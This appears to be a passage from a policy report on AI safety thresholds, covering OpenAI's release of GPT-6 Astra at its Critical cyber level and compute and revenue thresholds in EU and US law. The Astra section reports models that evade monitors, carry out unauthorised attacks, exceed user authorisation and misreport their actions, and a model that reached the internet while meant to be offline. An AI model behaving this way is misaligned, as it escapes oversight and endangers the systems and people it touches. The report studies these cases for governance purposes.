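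4. **Can an outsider measure capability well enough to check the required level?** If not, use a few widely spaced steps.
5. **Is there room for a ramp wider than the dominated range?** It has to end before the full safeguard becomes necessary. If there is too little room, start earlier or make the safeguard cheaper.

A ramp is the better choice only if the answer to all five questions is yes. Monitoring of ordinary use could qualify if the developer can measure capability reliably and random checks catch enough misuse. Biological classifiers fail the first question and probably the third, so they should start at full strength, with exemptions for vetted users. Protection of the weights also fails the first. Controls on AI research fail the fourth because nobody can yet measure the acceleration precisely, so a few early steps and an outside review of the developer's argument suit them better.

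Depending on the answers, a developer might combine a switch with a graded response, turning on a basic classifier for everyone at one threshold and then increasing human review as the model improves. In the example with $45 million in fixed costs, the designer should put more effort into making the classifier cheaper than into refining the ramp. Cutting the fixed cost by a third, to $30 million, would shrink the dominated range from 5.1 points to 3.4.

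## Taking a model across the line: GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its framework. Less than four weeks later, it began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had never had to apply the safeguards for that level, and its framework did not specify them.

### What the framework required

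Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carry out a new attack strategy against hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's concern is that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself.

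Before a model at the High level is released, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At Critical, the next level up, they must also do so during development.

The framework has appendices on what meets the High standard. For Critical, the only cyber instruction in the table of safeguards is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but the April 2025 version was still in force when Astra reached it.

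*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. It also objected that safeguards at any level should be "sufficiently minimizing" risk, so the phrase doesn't specify how much stronger the Critical standard should be than the High one.

The written rules in the 2023 version were stricter. With safeguards in place, a model had to score "high" or below for OpenAI to develop it further, and "medium" or below for OpenAI to deploy it. Astra's safeguards would have had to lower its score by two levels before release. But the same critic thought it was confused to score a model with its safeguards in place, because such a model can refuse a direct request and still be jailbroken.

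The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to rivals, and Fortune (2025) interpreted this as applying even to "critical risk" models. OpenAI based its decision to release Astra on its own safeguards and did not invoke this provision in the announcement.

### Two causes of delay

OpenAI was already slowing down when Astra neared the threshold. In July its models had breached Hugging Face's systems. Astra took no part in the breach, but OpenAI stopped some of Astra's training while it secured its research systems. Much of that training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its actions.

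| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| After the July breach | Paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use internet tools | Hugging Face |
| After the July breach | Paused some RL training for two weeks, including some of Astra's | Hugging Face |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical; paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls | Threshold |
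| 28 August | Restarted its largest RL run, for a future version of Astra | Both |
| 1 September | Declared that Astra had reached Critical | Threshold |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra | |

On 18 August OpenAI described the two-week pause as part of its response to both the breach and the early evidence about Astra, but on 1 September it attributed the pause to the breach alone. It held back the largest run for longer while it set higher standards for the training environment, and it did not say how much of that delay was due to the breach and how much to the evidence about Astra.

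The threshold had clearer effects on day-to-day work. From 7 August, OpenAI required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and eleven days later a significant number of projects were still waiting to meet that standard. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first. It also began monitoring all use of Astra that involved tools. For other models as capable as Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, it required monitoring only during RL training and evaluations.

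The threshold could have delayed the first release by at most 27 days, from 7 August to 3 September. The actual delay may have been shorter, since OpenAI's announcements don't give an earlier planned release date. OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, because training and tests that met the new controls could continue.

It is debatable whether this satisfied the instruction to halt. OpenAI could argue that it specified the Critical standard when it listed the new controls on 7 August, so work that met them could go on. But the list described what the company was doing in general terms, such as "restricted network and tool access". An outsider couldn't use it to determine whether a particular training run met the standard.

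### How OpenAI established the crossing

OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out a crossing to declaring one. Anthropic apparently needed about eleven months to resolve a similar doubt about biological weapons. Cyber capability is easier to confirm because testers can run a model against real software and see whether its exploit works, without waiting for a laboratory trial on people.

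Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in a browser engine that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploits.

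This is strong evidence that Astra can do the kind of work described in the first condition. It is weaker evidence that Astra can do it across "many" critical systems, since OpenAI's announcement gives detailed examples only from browsers and one operating system. OpenAI still had to judge how far the results would extend to other software. It didn't say which condition Astra had met, though its summary resembles the first.

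Later results suggest that OpenAI was right not to wait for more examples. CNA reported that GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released in November, had helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. However, GPT-6 Cyber is a different model from Astra, and the figures come from OpenAI.

Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a 60-question test of practical knowledge relevant to biological threats. Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability, but it refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The higher score may overstate what Astra knows, but if OpenAI relied on the lower one, developers would benefit from testing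 models that refuse to answer. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution.

### Safeguards and restricted access

OpenAI had to protect against both people who misuse Astra and harmful actions by the model itself. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests that used jailbreaks to seek forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cut the failure rate by almost four-fifths.

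That comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from systems built to defeat those earlier models, so they do worse. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to resist familiar attacks, the company took half the prompts from an attacking system it had not used in training.

A refusal rate of 91.5% would also be far too low if it were the only defence. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that screen for misuse, investigates suspicious accounts, and has Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it considers high-risk. The published refusal rate doesn't measure how well these defences work together.

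OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and tool use to guard against harmful actions by the model. Simple detectors run continuously and pass anything suspicious to more capable automated reviewers. When Astra is used inside the company, the most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI extended a similar system to customers' use of Astra with tools.

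The public version refuses advanced cyber tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. At first only a small group of testers could use those abilities. OpenAI planned to extend them to defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for approved users.

OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including cyber defence. They could also interrupt long tasks or tasks that seem unrelated to security. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex might have to review an action before Astra continued, while a task run through the developer interface would stop. The company expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wants, but did not estimate how often it would happen.

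Even a low error rate could affect many people. Suppose, hypothetically, that users run a million tasks, of which ten are malicious. If the safeguards stop all ten but also one in every thousand legitimate tasks, they stop about 1,010 tasks, 99% of them legitimate. A developer that reports how many attacks its safeguards block should therefore also report how much ordinary work they interrupt.

### What outside testers found

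The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined Astra before release. It found that the model had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, in particular much greater control over its written reasoning. AISI didn't test whether Astra does evade monitors. It also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how well monitors could follow Astra when it worked as an agent.

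OpenAI found a similar problem. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. The company considered the release safe partly because Astra was less likely to break rules. But this makes the case for release depend more on alignment, even though monitoring, one of the main ways to check alignment, had become less reliable.

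OpenAI's own alignment tests were encouraging. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face breach, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack decoy systems outside its assigned task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Six days after release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings, especially if the model may recognise that it is being tested.

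However, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that AISI later found that, in simulations, Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains. Such attacks tamper with software that others rely on. This test and OpenAI's used different tasks, so both results may be correct, but OpenAI's perfect score does not apply to every setting.

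### Who decided that the safeguards were enough

Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses whether the safeguards suffice. The group should try to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees it.

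OpenAI therefore defined the Critical standard, judged whether it had met that standard and approved the release. Its staff were best placed to understand the model, and it brought in outside testers. But the framework gives those testers no power to delay a release, even if they run out of time, as AISI did with some of its tests.

OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements that will let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on the company's largest RL run. This should make it harder for OpenAI to overlook a weak safeguard, though the company still makes the final decision.

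### How steep the cliff was

The step from High to Critical was much smaller in practice than on paper, where it went from safeguards the company already had to a complete halt. At the trend of 15 points a year used earlier, a 27-day delay sets a developer back about 1.1 points, compared with 30 points for a two-year pause. Monitoring and lost business add to the burden, but it remains far smaller than that of a halt lasting several years.

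The step was smaller partly because OpenAI had been strengthening its defences against cyber misuse with each launch since February, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. It already had refusals, classifiers and restricted access, and for GPT-5.6 it added detectors that read a model's internal activity. Astra's protections against misuse largely extended this work.

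The changes inside the company were more abrupt. Within a day of concluding that it couldn't rule out Critical, OpenAI announced stricter controls and paused work that did not meet them. It encrypted saved versions of the model and required each one to pass alignment tests before employees could use it. Even then, OpenAI restricted Astra's use for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent. The Hugging Face breach had already forced OpenAI to start some of this work, so without the breach, the same threshold might have caused a longer delay.

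OpenAI could also keep the increase in safeguards small because it had never specified the Critical standard, so it was free to choose safeguards it could build in a few weeks. Anthropic's upper levels were similarly undefined, but people expected them to require protection against state-backed attackers, which was not achievable. OpenAI's freedom made it easier to declare honestly that the model had crossed the threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were sufficient or just what OpenAI could feasibly build.

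The next Critical models were easier to release. On 27 October, eight weeks after declaring Astra Critical, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to most paying ChatGPT users and to developers. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra has the protections built for Astra and costs half as much to use as GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI gives entering invoices into accounting software as an example of a suitable task. Much of the work needed to release a Critical model evidently had to be done only once, which gives a developer less reason to hide that later models have crossed the threshold.

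### Held back for a different reason

On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The newer model was more likely to go beyond what users had authorised and to misreport what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. Mint also reports that the model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

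The cyber threshold can't explain why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra but not its successor. Astra was already at the highest level, Critical, so its successor had no higher threshold to cross, however much its cyber capability grew. The models differed in how they tended to behave. The framework does cover misalignment as part of assessing whether safeguards are sufficient, and a Critical model that exceeds its authority could fail that assessment. But a developer that relied only on capability thresholds to decide when to look for such problems could miss them in a model that was no more capable than the last.

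Incidents also stopped more training than the threshold did. On 20 September, another OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline reached the internet during training. Monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but about two and a half hours passed before the run stopped. If the 30-minute rule from August applied, staff missed it by a wide margin. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

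OpenAI is moving towards reviews that don't depend on a capability threshold. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day the shelving became public, argues that developers should have to document safety before they continue any frontier RL run. OpenAI also now requires safety reviews between stages of development, and these can catch a badly behaved model at any level of capability.

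As far as its public statements show, the company has not yet put these changes into a new version of the framework. In August it promised a rewrite, and in September it was still working on a document to codify its new practices. When GPT-6.1 Terra came out in late October, Help Net Security still cited the April 2025 version, with its instruction to halt until somebody specifies the Critical standard.

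## Compute and revenue thresholds in law

OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its Critical level. Legislators can't easily make a law's coverage depend on such a finding, because a company has to know whether the law covers it before it has a finished model to test. They have therefore mostly based their thresholds on training compute, sometimes combined with the developer's revenue.

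### Why legislators count computation

Developers can estimate compute early because they have to budget for the chips. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. A run of 10^25 FLOP would therefore occupy about 5,300 of these chips for ten weeks, or about 13,000 if they averaged 40% of their rated speed. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that, under the recitals of the EU's AI Act, developers are expected to know in advance that they will cross the threshold, since training takes considerable planning.

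Compute also correlates with capability. Models trained with more compute tend to make fewer prediction errors, a pattern known as a scaling law, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and hard to manipulate, because a developer that cuts compute usually gets a weaker model. Training costs also rise with compute, so most small companies stay below the threshold without needing an exemption.

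The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a more practical reason for using compute. The Commission thought it infeasible to list every capability that makes a model general-purpose, whereas compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number. The Commission still calls compute an imperfect proxy and may use benchmarks in future.

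Revenue is even easier to establish because it is in the company's accounts, but it indicates whether a company can afford to comply, not whether it is dangerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report requested by California's governor, advises against relying on general measures of company size. A size threshold could miss a small company that builds influential models, as DeepSeek did, and could catch a huge firm in another industry that is only experimenting with AI.

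### The EU's line at 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act has two compute thresholds. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines and helps identify general-purpose AI models, meaning those that can competently do a wide range of tasks. It is only indicative, so a model that only transcribes speech isn't general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP.

The Act itself sets the higher threshold. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 51*, current as of 27 July 2026, the law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that about 20 models appeared to be above this threshold at the end of 2024, and that no known model was above 10^26 FLOP. Compute for the largest training runs was growing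 about fourfold a year, a rate at which it rises from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52* text, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, so the deadline can fall before training ends. The developer may argue in the notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. According to the Commission, the criteria include capability evaluations, number of users, scalability and access to tools.

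### Two models on either side

Suppose two European companies train general-purpose models, one with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and the other with 1.01 × 10^25. The difference is 2%, which at fourfold growth a year is about five days of progress. Unless the Commission designates the smaller model or accepts a rebuttal for the larger one, their duties differ as follows, according to the articles reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*:

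| Duty | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model | Yes, unless the model is open-source | Yes |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notification to the Commission | No | Yes |
| Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | Yes |
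| Tracking and reporting of serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | No | Yes |

A developer that publishes its weights under a free licence takes on more new duties at the threshold than other developers do, because it also loses its exemption from the documentation duties.

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which compute the developer counts. Recital 111 of the Act includes compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the scaling laws describe that run and developers fine-tune a model many times. A model with 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training and another 8% of fine-tuning is below the threshold under their rule but above it under the recital.

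They also point out that no standard method exists for measuring compute, but consider the details unimportant while compute grows so fast. That is true for the industry as a whole, but for a company within a few percent of the threshold, the method determines whether any of the last five requirements in the table apply.

### A second line for companies that modify models

The Commission's guidelines treat a company that fine-tunes someone else's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The criterion applies only to these downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that further training by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle.

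The second threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a company becomes a provider once it adds more than 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the company can add up to 10^25 FLOP without becoming a provider. The same amount of extra training can therefore make a company the provider of a weak model but leave it with no provider duties for a much stronger one.

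A company that can't be expected to know or estimate the original model's training compute can use fallback values, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as one third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and one third of 10^23 for others. Suppose the original model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that knows this has a threshold of 2 × 10^25. One that doesn't has a threshold of about 3.3 × 10^24, one sixth as high, so secrecy about the original model makes the rule stricter for its customers.

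Crossing this threshold adds little burden, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits the documentation to the changes made and the new training data. Most companies won't come near the threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of initial training compute. The largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, took up to about 14%.

The rule is weaker against a company that modifies a model in stages. Three modifications of 15% each add up to 45%, but Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether to add them together. The one-third threshold may also be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning improves performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reaches 14.4% of initial compute. They recommended that US rules count fine-tuning above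 15%.

### California and New York

American states set their compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's and add a test of company size. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which are those that have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

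New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill's threshold was based partly on spending, and a frontier model had to cost more than $100 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue test. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
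|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Any developer above 10^26 operations | Publish basic information with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life; protect whistleblowers |
| SB 53 | Developers also above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use |
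| RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

Neither law specifies which capability should trigger which safeguard. SB 53 requires a large developer to define its own capability thresholds and explain how it applies them. A company above the legal threshold must therefore have a framework, but the company decides what that framework requires when a model becomes dangerous. A company can change its capability thresholds, but in California it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

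The revenue test also creates a cliff. If two companies have equally capable models but one has revenue of $499 million and the other $501 million, only the second has to publish a framework. Some companies may try to stay just below the line, as French firms did at 50 employees, but a fast-growing AI company would give up a lot of revenue to avoid some reports. Breaking the rule could also cost less than staying small, because the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of revenue for a company at the threshold.

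The bigger problem is that a developer with little revenue can still build a dangerous model. A start-up with billions from investors but hardly any customers could train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have covered that start-up, because it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

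### How a capable model can stay below the line

Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, would take 1.25 × 10^24 three years later. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadrupled every year, it would grow from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the same period. A fixed threshold would therefore miss newer models with the ability that once caused concern, and would also cover a growing number of models far from the frontier.

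Training compute doesn't reliably rank models by capability, even within one company. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older and generally weaker GPT-4.5, because it did more post-training on a smaller model. This matters little for a law whose threshold is well below both models, but a threshold between them would have covered the weaker GPT-4.5 and not GPT-5.

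A model can produce better answers by using more computation to reason for longer or try several solutions, and this computation doesn't count as training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can usually replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times more computation per answer can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase.

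They recommend that regulators account for this computation when calculating thresholds. That is difficult because users partly decide how long a model runs after its release. Spending 1,000 times more on every answer for millions of customers is also expensive, but an attacker with a single valuable target might be willing to pay that much.

Distillation lets a developer train a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" and get much of the teacher's ability with less compute. If both models are below the threshold, the EU rules leave it unclear whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators assume distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten, so a student trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could count as 2 × 10^25.

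New York's legislature tried a different remedy in the version of its bill passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Coverage depends on where a model's ability came from, and no one has to estimate how much compute distillation saved, though a regulator still has to find out which model was the teacher.

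Developers can also expand a trained model, enlarging it and continuing training instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this saves 20 to 76% of the compute. If an expanded model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP in total, training an equivalent model from scratch would take between 7.5 × 10^24 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. That range includes the 10^25 threshold, so a regulator would have to choose a figure, and a developer could dispute it.

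Splitting training between companies may let a model avoid a compute threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the addition is only 28% of the original, so the second company isn't a provider under the one-third criterion. The Commission could argue that the Act's threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind a model, or it could designate the resulting model as posing systemic risk. Drafters can prevent this dispute by counting all the compute used to produce the weights, whoever paid for it. SB 53 similarly counts affiliates' revenue toward its revenue threshold.

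A model trained only on biological data may be dangerous with far less compute than a chatbot. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, therefore set the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold.

Most of these remedies replace a measured quantity with an estimated one. Each makes the number a better proxy for capability but gives up some of the simplicity that made compute attractive. A regulator that applied all of them might do better to test the model's capabilities directly.

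### A first filter, or an obsolete proxy

In her 2024 paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker questions whether training compute is a good enough proxy for risk and warns that the thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Pistillo and Villalobos quote her objection that many techniques "dramatically improve performance but are currently completely ignored by compute thresholds". They also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who says the EU's threshold encourages developers to fit their models under it without making them less dangerous.

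Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy but think Hooker overlooks what the thresholds are for. In their view, a compute threshold should identify models that deserve a closer look, and more precise measures, such as capability evaluations, should then determine the safeguards. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then only have to do some tests and paperwork. They think both the executive order and the AI Act mostly work this way.

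Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend compute thresholds on similar grounds. They distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, such as registration and documentation requirements. A poor proxy is a serious problem for a ban on deployment, because a ban requires carefully weighing costs and benefits. For registration, they consider the harm from covering a few extra companies "practically negligible" compared with what the government learns.

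Using compute as a first filter answers the complaint that compute thresholds catch harmless models, but not that they miss dangerous ones. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, nobody has to run the evaluation that would reveal the danger. Heim and Koessler reply that anything more accurate is too hard to measure early enough, and they suggest adding other measures, such as number of users, as compute becomes less informative. The dispute is therefore largely about how many dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and that number grows as algorithms improve.

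Bommasani and colleagues take a position between these two. They advise against using training compute alone and conclude that, if legislators use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They would choose the metric to suit the law's purpose: headcount or revenue to spare start-ups, tests of the relevant capability to prevent misuse, and the number of people using the model to limit widespread disruption.

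They would then check three practical properties of the measure:

- **When it becomes known.** A developer can't change how it handles training data if it learns that the law covers it only after release.
- **How hard it is to measure.** Without agreement on the method, the parties will argue about the number instead of the risk.
- **Whether outsiders can verify it.** An earlier AI rule in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it covered them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite it as a warning that such a rule can fail because companies conclude that it doesn't.

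Compute does well on the first and fairly well on the second. On the third, the two papers differ in emphasis. Heim and Koessler expect cloud companies to be able to verify a customer's usage without revealing the customer's secrets. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders may need a way to monitor the chips before they can verify compute, but can repeat a test of the finished model. Verification is probably hardest for the largest developers, since a company that trains in its own data centres has no cloud provider to check its figure.

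### What softens a legal cliff

The simplest way to reduce the cliff effect is to require little at the first threshold. If crossing a compute threshold costs $1 million a year in notifications and tests, the dominated range is 0.1 points, compared with 6 points for the $60 million of safeguards in the earlier illustration. The expensive safeguards can then depend on the test results. That later stage still has a cliff, but it is based on evidence about the model itself.

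The AI Act only partly follows this pattern, because its 10^25 threshold also triggers duties to mitigate risks and protect the model. How much a developer has to do depends on the risks it finds, so crossing the threshold adds less work for the developer of a harmless model. Heim and Koessler would also allow precautionary safeguards at a compute threshold, provided the developer can remove them if they prove unnecessary.

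The Act's presumption is rebuttable, which helps a developer whose model used a lot of compute but isn't especially capable. According to the Commission's FAQ, the extra duties end when the Commission tells the developer that it accepts the rebuttal. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the compute threshold. A developer therefore can't gain time by filing a weak rebuttal, but one with a good case has to be ready to comply until the Commission answers.

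The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which reduces the reward for stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This power is also the main protection against the loopholes, since the Commission can designate a distilled or unusually efficient model without calculating its equivalent compute. But the Commission has to know that the model exists and is dangerous, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The power also makes the law less predictable. A designated developer can ask for reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons.

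Phase-in periods give companies time to prepare. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties with fines on 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's other rules, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this timetable did not change.

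These dates give developers time to prepare when the law first takes effect, but not when they cross the threshold later. A developer that crosses 10^25 FLOP in 2028 gets two weeks to notify the Commission and no grace period for the other duties. SB 53's revenue test allows more time because it uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company that passes $500 million in June becomes a large developer the following January, so it has about six months to write its framework.

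Any fixed threshold also needs a schedule for revising it, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler give reasons to lower a compute threshold, since better algorithms make models trained with the same compute more dangerous. They also give reasons to raise it, since cheaper chips bring more small companies under it and experience may show that the models it covers are harmless. California requires its Department of Technology to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to enact them.

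The Commission can act faster because the AI Act requires it to amend the threshold when necessary through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't reopen the law. In July 2026, two years after the EU adopted the Act, the threshold was still 10^25 FLOP. If the largest training runs grew fourfold each year, they would have become about 16 times bigger over that period. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legislators also make it possible to replace the measure itself, because changing the number won't help if training compute stops tracking what models can do.
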